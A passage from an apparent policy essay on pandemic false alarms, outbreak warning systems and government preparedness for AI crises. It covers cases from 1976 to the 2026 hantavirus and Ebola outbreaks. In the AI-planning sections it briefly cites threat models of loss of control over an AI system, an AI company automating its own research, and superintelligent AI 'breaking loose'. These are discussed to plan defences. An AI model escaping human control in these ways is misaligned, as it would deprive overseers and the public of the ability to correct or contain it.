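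The word "pandemic" added to the confusion. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that specialists define a pandemic by how far a disease spreads, not by how lethal it is. But until May 2009, a page on WHO's website mentioned enormous numbers of deaths in its description of a pandemic. WHO removed the phrase only weeks before declaring one, and critics suspected that WHO had loosened the definition on purpose.

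In June 2010 the journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ that some experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance in 2004 had received money from companies that sold flu drugs and vaccines. WHO had not published these interests. It had also kept secret the names of the members of the emergency committee that advised Chan, because it said secrecy would protect them from outside pressure. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the secrecy that month and said that governments had wasted large sums.

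A review committee set up under the IHR reported in May 2011, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the inquiry into the 1976 programme. The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing and said that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity, for the confusion over the definition and for keeping its advisers secret, but said critics should judge the decisions by what officials knew at the time. Some critics were unlikely to accept the verdict of a committee WHO had appointed, but they never produced evidence that the money had changed a decision. The secrecy still did damage, because outsiders could not check whether the advice was independent.

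Memories of 1976 also affected the response. American officials had to reassure people about Guillain-Barré syndrome while offering them the new vaccine, according to the medical trade-press report *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, found that although officials had carefully studied Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons, public views of the vaccine's safety still differed from the government's message. Science News' *No flu vaccine link to Guillain-Barré syndrome found* reports 11 cases in the largest group studied, nearly 90 million people vaccinated in China, which is no more than would normally occur.

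### The link to the late Ebola alarm

Critics often say that the complaints about 2009 made WHO too timid in 2014. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak that March, and by June the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. Chan did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, after more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people. If the backlash caused the delay, false alarms can lead to deaths in a later emergency, which makes the argument for waiting much stronger.

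The backlash against WHO's 2009 swine flu declaration may have made officials more cautious about Ebola in 2014, but the evidence for other causes is more direct. The timing fits, and Margaret Chan was Director-General in both years. However, she declared a public health emergency of international concern over polio on 5 May 2014, while Ebola was spreading in West Africa, so she had not become unwilling to declare emergencies in general. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that internal documents from June 2014 showed other reasons for holding back on Ebola. Officials worried about angering the affected countries, harming their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had also cut its budget for responding to outbreaks.

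The same suspicion arose over COVID-19. In the interview *Unprepared* (2020), Nils Gilman asked Andrew Lakoff, a sociologist who studies global health, whether the 2009 charge that WHO had "cried wolf" made it slower to raise the alarm in January 2020. Lakoff said he did not know, but thought WHO might instead have relied too heavily on its success in containing SARS, another coronavirus, in 2003.

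### Whether people stop listening

Neustadt and Fineberg expected the CDC to be accused of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. They thought the effect on the general public had been small, but they were much less sure of this and admitted that nobody had good information.

Better evidence comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue many and can check which came true. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people. Dow and Cutter found much less effect in *Crying Wolf* (1998), a survey of coastal residents in North and South Carolina. Weeks before Hurricane Fran approached, Hurricane Bertha had led to evacuation orders that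 many residents turned out not to need. Few residents said that this false alarm had influenced their decision about whether to evacuate for Fran.

LeClerc and Joslyn tested the cry wolf effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Volunteers repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a forecast and a recommendation that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice, but the advisers of 1976 did not share their own probability estimates.

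For pandemics the evidence is thinner and more worrying. Peretti-Watel and colleagues reported in Eurosurveillance in 2013 that the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from about 9 per cent in 2005 to 38 per cent in 2010. The false alarm could account for much less than the full rise, because the surveys were five years apart and the French campaign was controversial for its cost and organisation as well as for the mildness of the disease. Together these studies suggest that people tolerate an occasional false alarm but respond less when false alarms are common or officials seem untrustworthy.

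People may also mistake a success for a false alarm. Suppose officials respond to 100 threats, half of them real, and every response works. The public sees 100 alarms and no disasters, and may conclude that every alarm was false. Gilman quotes a Harvard Business Review article which argues that early action is therefore unattractive to politicians, because measures that work will look like an overreaction afterwards.

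Officials could use the same argument to excuse any alarm, so it needs checking against what happened. One test is whether the threat had disappeared before the response began, and another is whether places that did nothing suffered. The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme fails both tests. The virus had vanished from Fort Dix by the end of February, seven months before the first vaccinations, and no swine flu pandemic struck countries without a mass programme.

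### Waiting for evidence about AI

Some of the disputed alarms about AI are estimates of the chance that it will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base restrictions on these figures. Forecasters have to use their own judgement because extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory. By contrast, insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of smaller impacts with physics.

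Their judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds. They gave these probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| People with strong forecasting records | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

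A good record at predicting elections is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks, because scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating them. If a forecaster gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 per cent chance, the event will almost certainly not happen and the forecaster's score will suffer very little. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the perfect forecaster had the better score.

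They conclude that those who want to restrict AI must justify their estimates, because a government should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their criticism of the estimates is convincing, but their conclusion about policy needs a further premise, because a risk can be large even when estimates of it are unreliable. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this is itself a prediction about an unprecedented event, so their doubts about forecasting apply equally to it.

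Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call this approach resilience and prefer it to restricting powerful models to a few organisations. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure, while stronger defences in areas such as computer security would be useful whoever had the models.

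Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues called for faster collection of evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025. They want policy both to rest on evidence and to produce it. Governments would encourage companies to test models before release and to disclose more about their safety practices. They would also monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith. Casper and colleagues want similar things from process rules.

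The two groups of researchers therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, and neither gives politicians a reason to wait while companies decide what to disclose. But more information will not settle what finding should lead a government to restrict a model. Alexander asked the CDC's advisers the same question in 1976, and it is much easier to answer before a government has committed itself.

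## The case for preparing responses instead of predicting threats

Some people think governments should answer Alexander's question in advance by deciding what finding should trigger a response. They would also have governments build the means to respond before anyone knows which threat is coming. Because they distrust forecasts of rare disasters, they would fund capacities useful in many possible futures, such as laboratories that can expand testing quickly. With triggers already agreed, officials would not have to argue about probabilities during a crisis.

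Under the cost-loss rule, a capacity that costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 100 is worth building if the chance of needing it exceeds 1 per cent. Suppose it would work against any of ten threats, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of arriving. No single threat reaches the threshold, but together they bring the expected saving to 2, twice the cost. Preparing this way takes less prediction because nobody has to know which threat is most likely, but somebody still has to judge that the total risk is large enough and that the capacity would work against each threat.

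### The UK's plans for influenza

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad had believed that the UK was among the best-prepared countries.

Officials had planned around two scenarios. The first was a flu pandemic, which in the 2019 version made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. The second, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, was a new disease that made about 2,000 people ill and killed 200. COVID-19 fell between the two. Officials had planned contact tracing and quarantine only for small outbreaks, so nobody had prepared to use them on a national scale.

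The only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Officials then thought they would almost certainly be unable to stop a new virus from spreading, and aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks while encouraging healthy people to carry on as normal. They did not mention suppression, which means restricting contact so severely that an epidemic shrinks. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers in effect abandoned the strategy. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the Inquiry that lockdown was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines on when to impose one.

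Officials had held many pandemic exercises, but none tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The health department had started to study quarantine methods in East Asia but put the work on hold because of other priorities. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that South Korea had been able to contain much larger outbreaks than the UK could, and called this the key difference between the two countries.

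These findings only partly support the claim that forecasts fail. British officials had rightly expected a pandemic, and the official death toll by June 2023, about 226,000, was far below their worst case. Hallett also concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, which are both coronavirus diseases. Matt Hancock, health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, argued that planning to cope with mass deaths instead of preventing them was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had an obvious interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, but his argument is convincing. Correctly forecasting a coronavirus would have helped very little if officials had still thought that trying to stop it was pointless.

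Hallett recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios instead of one worst case, and give less weight to how likely each is. Katharine Hammond, who had run the government's emergency planning unit, said it had lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. One way to address that problem is to build general capacities. Wormald said his department had been "overreliant on plans" and now thought more about flexible capabilities that it could combine to suit the disease.

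### How an if-then commitment works

A capacity to respond helps only if somebody decides to use it, and an if-then commitment settles as much of that decision as possible beforehand. A government worried that AI models will help novices make biological weapons would first set a threshold, such as a given improvement in novices' performance on relevant tasks. It would choose a test to show whether a model has reached the threshold and decide how often to run it. It would also specify the response, which might be tighter security, restricted access or a halt to the model's release. Finally, it would name the people who will judge the test result and the official who can order the response.

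Nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. If progress is slow, the government keeps testing and the heavier measures never take effect. SciTechDaily reports that a group of leading AI scientists wanted policies like this, with strict requirements that would apply automatically if AI advanced rapidly and relax if progress slowed. Several AI developers have made similar commitments in their own safety frameworks, but a company can bind only itself. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments need to know who will act, and with what legal powers and staff, well before a model crosses a threshold.

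An if-then commitment does require a prediction about which capabilities will be dangerous. People may also disagree about where the threshold should be, or whether a model has crossed it, and do nothing while they argue. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) supports this objection with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to contribute enough as a group to avert a shared catastrophe. When players did not know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate.

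Those experiments apply better to rival companies or countries than to a single regulator. A government with the power to halt a release can do so without the developer's agreement, but it needs a test it can defend in public. Rivals have no such power over one another, so each may hold back because it expects the others to.

Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority, which would publish scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Each party could see what the others intended to do even if they disagreed about how likely a scenario was, but the registry would not settle an argument over an ambiguous test result. The authority would need the power to enforce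 the bonds, and Mengesha expects companies to resist firm triggers because these would limit managers' freedom.

### Rating what a government would need

Mengesha and colleagues borrow capability-based planning from defence and homeland security. Planners take a set of scenarios, work out what a government would need to be able to do in each, and look for abilities that many of them require. The researchers cite the UK's flu plans as a warning against planning around a forecast, and say the plans failed because people without symptoms spread COVID-19. That explanation is doubtful, because Hallett lists widespread infection without symptoms in past flu pandemics too.

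Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. Within each class they varied three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations. For biology, the features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether that person is authorised to use the AI for the purpose, and whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread. They wanted scenarios that differed as much as possible, not the most likely ones. Eight scenarios in each of four classes would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

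Planners have good reason to choose scenarios systematically. In the 2000s, American planners used 15 national scenarios to work out what capabilities the country needed. Twelve involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities favoured defences against it.

A capability in this system is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model already in use. The researchers listed 65. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

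- **Applicable:** Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **Deployable:** Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

The raters then score the capability from 1 to 3 on both effectiveness and externalities (the harm that using it would cause). Each scenario also has a severity score. A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims.

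| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful |
| Decisive-only | It would change the course of the crisis and is not severely harmful |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It is at least partly effective, has no substitute, and the scenario threatens humanity's existence |

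Suppose raters judge that only shutting down a widely used AI service would end a crisis, but that doing so would cause severe and lasting harm to people who rely on it. The shutdown counts under the load-bearing rule but not under the no-regret, decisive-only or do-no-harm rules. A capability's rank under a rule depends on the share of scenarios in which it counts.

In a pilot, mobilising the relevant institutions and taking joint international action ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the finding holds up, governments could improve coordination before agreeing on how likely the threats are or how much risk to accept. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models counted in 32 per cent, the highest share.

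The agreement between the other rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all accept partial effectiveness, which favours a capability that helps a little in almost every crisis. When the researchers required a capability to change the course of the crisis, the ranking changed. Coordination may therefore help in most crises without being enough to end one.

The pilot was also very small. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. They did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts, and they call the ranking tentative. They gave every scenario equal weight to avoid forecasting, but they acknowledge that choosing which scenarios to include is itself a way of weighting them. Their method doesn't specify when a government should act, so it would also need if-then triggers.

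Two of their recommendations are sensible even if the ratings are wrong. Governments should name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and check which contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators they could rely on. These steps are cheap but may not achieve much by themselves. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so a government that had prepared only the cheap ones would still fail.

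### Who would take charge

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, worried that the US government was arranging to test AI models without preparing for what the tests might find. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, he asked what officials would do if they learned that a new model could help develop weapons of mass destruction, and expected a rushed response. He proposed the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy as a template. Congress had told the office to clarify which agency does what and to run drills, and had made it the President's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness. Wasil thought AI emergencies would need the same things, though he acknowledged that scientists understand biological threats better than AI threats.

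In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three scenarios to see what the government lacked. In one, an AI company automates its own research and its employees become alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact. The researchers recommended a hotline staffed by specialists, regular interviews with AI company employees, and inspectors based inside the companies. They also recommended an AI emergency unit, and response plans with stated triggers that officials would practise in drills.

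China has added AI to its existing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

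Zhang and colleagues argue that if-then commitments would fit the first two phases. Developers would announce their tests, thresholds and safeguards during the prevention phase, then run the tests at set intervals as monitoring. China can use an existing system instead of inventing a chain of command. But the researchers describe China's preparation for catastrophic AI risks as underdeveloped, and current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

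A government can use its plan for an AI emergency only if it recognises that one has begun. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* (late 2025, probably first published in TIME), Jon Truby imagines an emergency in which card payments fail and ambulances go to the wrong addresses. He expects the first signs to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, with AI's role becoming clear only later, if at all. A bank regulator would then be dealing with a payments problem and an ambulance service with a dispatch problem, and neither would have an obvious reason to declare an AI emergency.

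WHO's Director-General can at least raise an international alarm over an outbreak, but no international official has similar authority over AI. Truby, in the later article *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, calls for a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. In the UK, Mengesha and colleagues found that the government had given no organisation the job of working out what capabilities an AI crisis would require.

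### Plans without money or staff

A government can easily neglect its own preparations, as has since happened with the pandemic office that Wasil admired. Congress never appropriated money for it, according to the television station KVIA, so it relied on staff paid by other organisations. It had 15 employees in 2024, and Think Global Health reports that all had gone by the end of June 2025, although the law still required the White House to maintain the office.

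Reports differ on whether anyone was leading the office. The news outlet NOTUS describes Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist who resigned that summer, as the official appointed to run it. Think Global Health says his appointment never took effect and he worked for the National Security Council instead. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* now lists Sara Brenner as director. The office had two employees in 2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run it "as an army of one".

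Governments also ignore plans they already have. The Obama administration left its successors a playbook for responding to dangerous outbreaks. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' page, Trump administration officials received a briefing on it during Trump's first year in office and then shelved it.

The experience of the United States suggests that preparation is not enough. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' capacities to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, ranked the United States first of 195 countries and the UK second. More than a million Americans later died of COVID-19. Hallett observes that the UK was prepared only to carry out its 2011 strategy. High scores on the index did not guarantee that leaders would use their countries' laboratories and plans well.

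More Americans might have died without those capacities, so the death toll does not show that they were useless. South Korea's experience also suggests that capacity can help when officials have practised using it. During a MERS outbreak in 2015, the country used border controls and other measures to limit the spread. The objection is therefore strong against plans that exist only on paper, but much weaker against trained staff and working laboratories.

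Standing response capacity costs money every year, while the benefit may come decades later under a different government. Hallett cites an estimate that COVID-19 will cost the UK government more than £376 billion in extra spending. If, for illustration, a standing capacity cost £1 billion a year, it would cost £50 billion over 50 years and would pay for itself by avoiding about 13 per cent of one such bill in that time. This calculation leaves out interest and the value of lives saved. A minister who cut the capacity would still save £1 billion at once, and probably nobody would notice the loss until the next pandemic.

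Hallett's recommendations would make such neglect easier to see. She wants the UK to hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each government would publish the findings within three months and a plan for fixing the faults within six.

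## Whether outbreak warnings lead to action

Exercises and trained staff achieve little if officials learn of an outbreak too late or don't act on the warning. Governments have had a formal system for warning each other of outbreaks since 2007, when the current International Health Regulations (IHR) took effect. It worked badly during COVID-19, and WHO's member states have since changed parts of it. Two outbreaks in 2026 give some idea of whether warnings now work better.

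### How the alarm works

Under the IHR, every state must have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When health officials find an event that might matter to other countries, they work through four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
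4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours. Officials do not need to identify the disease first, so a few unexplained deaths on a cruise ship with passengers from many countries would qualify. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human flu is enough.

The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts when officials have assessed the event, not when the first person falls ill, so a country can meet it and still be weeks late because nobody tested the early patients. Governments also have a reason to keep quiet, because other countries may respond with travel bans. Many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days of South Africa telling WHO about the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021. WHO therefore also looks for outbreaks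 in news reports and on social media, and can ask a state to verify what it finds. The state must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

The WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) when an extraordinary event threatens to spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. He usually consults an Emergency Committee of outside experts first, but the decision is his. If the affected states agree that there is an emergency, he can declare it at once and ask the committee afterwards what countries should do. This allowed him to declare the Ebola emergency in May 2026 before the committee had met.

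A WHO declaration helps governments and aid agencies justify more money, staff and surveillance, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). It does not require them to provide any of these, and WHO cannot fine a state that ignores its recommendations. States may also take stricter measures than WHO advises, but they must explain to WHO any that seriously disrupt international travel.

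### From the first cases to a pandemic

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leak, and ProMED, an online outbreak-alert service, asks its readers for information. |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases. WHO staff find the announcement online. |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports. |
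| 3 January | China gives WHO information on 44 cases. |
| 9 January | China announces that the cause is a new coronavirus. |
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome. |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China. |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus is spreading between people. |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and cannot agree. China locks down Wuhan. |
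| 30 January | The Director-General declares a PHEIC. |
| 11 March | He calls the outbreak a pandemic. Countries have reported more than 118,000 cases. |

The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response for WHO's member states, thought that doctors in Wuhan had been quick to notice the unusual pneumonia, but that the formal procedures for verifying the outbreak and declaring an emergency were far too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. Those procedures took a month, while news of the outbreak spread online within hours.

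Some information also reached other countries late. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before anyone published it. On 14 January 2020, WHO passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, though a WHO expert said the same day that limited spread was possible. The panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until someone showed otherwise.

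When the Emergency Committee met on 22 January, laboratories had confirmed fewer than 600 cases. Its members disagreed about whether to recommend a declaration, and several thought it was too early, given that there was no intermediate level of alert. Eight days later there were nearly 8,000 confirmed cases, fewer than 100 of them outside China, and the committee recommended a declaration. The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably already met the criteria on 22 January.

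Those eight days probably mattered less than the 41 days between the declaration and the day the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic. The panel called February 2020 a lost month. Several countries already had cases, but most governments waited to see how serious the outbreak would become. In *Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold*, Renda and Castro (2020) described the steps EU member states had taken by March as "gradual, sparse and inconsistent" and criticized the EU for taking far too long to recommend how countries should test people and reduce contact. Given how little governments did after the declaration, issuing it a week earlier would probably have made little difference.

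WHO's advice was partly responsible. On 30 January the committee urged countries to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, but it did not recommend restricting travel or trade. Governments were therefore following the advice when they kept their borders open, but ignoring it if they did not prepare to test people.

### Places that moved early

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, before China had replied to WHO. It had set up a national command centre after the SARS epidemic of 2003. It activated its epidemic command structure on 20 January, the day before it confirmed its first case. By the end of 2020 it had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19.

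South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, and promised them rapid approval. They approved the first test on 4 February. They could move quickly because the country had changed its rules after the 2015 MERS outbreak, when a shortage of tests had made the disease harder to contain. Singapore and Vietnam also acted early, and both had experienced SARS outbreaks.

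The panel gave this experience as one reason for the early action. This is convincing, because officials who had seen a coronavirus spread through hospitals did not need much persuading. But experience was not enough. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, more than in any other country outside Asia. *Lessons from COVID-19*, a Just Security article by Erik Dahl, who studies intelligence failures, says Canada's own outbreak-alert network also failed to provide a warning that officials could act on. Experience was not essential either, since New Zealand had almost no SARS cases and stopped the first wave with a strict lockdown in late March.

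In Taiwan and South Korea, earlier outbreaks had led to permanent changes in law and organisation, so officials already had the means to respond when the warning came. Geography also helped. Taiwan, Singapore and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, which makes arrivals much easier to control than in continental Europe.

### Three ways a warning can fail

The delays of early 2020 had different causes, although people often describe them all as a failure of warning. The response to an outbreak can be delayed because nobody has detected it, because people who know about it do not tell those who need to know, or because officials receive the warning and do not act.

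With COVID-19, there were delays in detection, confirmation and response. The virus spread for at least a few weeks before doctors noticed it in late December. Another three weeks passed before China confirmed that people were infecting one another. Most governments then took about six weeks to respond, even though WHO had publicly declared an emergency. For countries outside China, this inaction was the longest delay and the one they could most easily have avoided.

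Research on other disasters supports this emphasis. Nikki Ikani, who studies intelligence and security at Leiden University and King's College London, says in an interview for *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?* (Joi, 2026) that early warnings are often accurate but weaken as they pass through an organisation. She explains that officials soften a warning from a doctor or an engineer, or combine it with other information, until it reaches someone with power as one item among many. She lists psychological causes, such as assuming that tomorrow will resemble today, bureaucratic ones, such as divided responsibilities, and political ones, because some warnings threaten powerful interests. She thinks that in most cases small delays of all these kinds add up.

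One of her examples is the UK's reliance on its flu plans. Reports on two pandemic exercises in 2016, Alice and Cygnus, had warned that the plans were outdated, but the warnings led to very little change.

People who investigate a disaster look for earlier warnings and usually find some, but they rarely count the similar warnings that officials ignored without harm. To judge whether a minister should have listened, one would need to know how many other warnings the minister had received at the time and how many proved right.

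Dahl distinguishes strategic warnings, which describe a general danger, from tactical warnings about a particular threat as it develops. There were many strategic warnings of a pandemic. Renda and Castro cite a September 2019 warning from an international monitoring board that the world was not ready for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. In January of that year, Dan Coats, the US intelligence director, had also warned Congress about a pandemic. But he had warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change too, and Dahl asks where a policymaker who took all these warnings seriously would have started.

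Dahl thinks tactical warning was much weaker. American intelligence agencies mostly repeated public information about the coronavirus, some of it misleading. President Trump's briefing on 23 January 2020 included the "good news" that the virus did not seem very deadly. A Senate committee later found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had missed at least half of the cases entering the country in January and February, so officials wrongly assured the public that the virus was not spreading locally.

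An American official in February could honestly say that few cases had turned up, which makes it harder to blame inaction alone. But the figures were low partly because the United States had tested so few people. Because officials had not acted on the warning from abroad, they lacked the case data that would have warned them at home. According to a Think Global Health article on using AI for surveillance, a lack of information was also to blame, particularly about how people were travelling and mixing. Better data would have helped governments choose between measures, but they did not need it to start making tests. South Korea did so with the same international information that everyone else had.

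### What changed after COVID-19

In February 2026, six years after the COVID-19 declaration, WHO asked whether the world was better prepared and answered "yes and no". Among the improvements, it listed the amendments to the IHR that had taken effect in September 2025. (They do not bind the United States, which rejected them.)

The best-known amendment adds the pandemic emergency, a level above the ordinary PHEIC. The Director-General can declare one for an infectious disease that is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid international action involving all of government and society. The high-risk criterion allows the Director-General to declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

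The alert level that the amendments added above the PHEIC may help with the problem of February 2020, when many governments heard the formal alarm but responded only after the Director-General said "pandemic". The Director-General can now use a similar word with legal meaning. The new level less clearly addresses the committee's hesitation in January, when some members wanted an intermediate alert below the PHEIC for cases where a full declaration seemed premature. An ordinary PHEIC may now be easier to declare because it is no longer the highest level, but that depends on how Directors-General and committees behave.

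The amendments also did not give WHO the stronger powers that the Independent Panel had recommended, which were to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. A government that wants to hide an outbreak can still keep investigators out.

WHO has tried to reduce its dependence on governments through its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which it opened in Berlin in 2021 with German support. The hub's system uses AI to scan thousands of public sources a day for signs of outbreaks. More than 125 member states now use the system, according to Gulf News' *WHO Pandemic Hub sets ambitious goal to detect new outbreaks* (2026). The hub also supports a network of laboratories that sequence pathogens, and a second network of more than 2,000 modellers and data scientists it can call on in an emergency.

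In October 2026 WHO (2026) announced a new goal for the hub, that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. Whether countries can meet this goal depends largely on what counts as appearance. Ebola symptoms take between two and 21 days to develop after infection, so nobody could detect the first infection within a day. Health workers could perhaps recognise the first suspicious cluster of patients that quickly if they had the right tests, which faster news scanning would not provide.

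### The MV Hondius

The outbreaks of spring 2026 began after the amended IHR took effect but before WHO announced the 24-hour goal. Their dates can be compared with those of COVID-19.

| | COVID-19 | Hantavirus on the MV Hondius | Bundibugyo Ebola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known illness | December 2019 | 6 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 by the first official account, but genetic evidence puts the start in February |
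| WHO learns of the outbreak | 31 December | 2 May | 5 May |
| Officials announce or confirm the cause | 9 January | 2 May | 15 May |
| PHEIC | 30 January | None | 17 May |

The MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship, left Ushuaia in Argentina on 1 April with stops planned across the South Atlantic. According to WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026), a man on board fell ill on 6 April and died on 11 April. Nobody tested him for an infection. A woman who had been in close contact with him left the ship on 24 April and died in South Africa two days later, by which time another man was seriously ill.

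Doctors evacuated him to South Africa, where a broad set of tests for respiratory infections found nothing. A laboratory then tested him for hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, and found it on 2 May. The UK notified WHO of the cluster the same day.

From then on the system worked well. Argentina shared the passenger and crew lists with the countries concerned, and those still on board were advised to stay in their cabins. This mattered because the 147 people on the ship on 4 May came from 23 countries, and Andes virus, the type of hantavirus involved, can occasionally spread between people. WHO judged the global risk to be low. On 2 July it declared the outbreak over, having counted 13 cases, three of them fatal. Nobody had reported a new case since 25 May, according to ABC News' *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship over after last contact completes quarantine* (2026).

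The UK easily met the 24-hour duty, but the notification came 26 days after the first man fell ill and 21 days after he died. Almost all the delay came before anyone suspected hantavirus. A rare disease is hard to diagnose on a remote ship, and a single death from a respiratory illness would not usually alarm a ship's doctor. The virus spreads poorly between people, so the late detection did far less harm than it would have with a virus like the one that causes COVID-19.

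### The Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic

Late detection did much more harm in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. Investigators reached the area, and on 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease.

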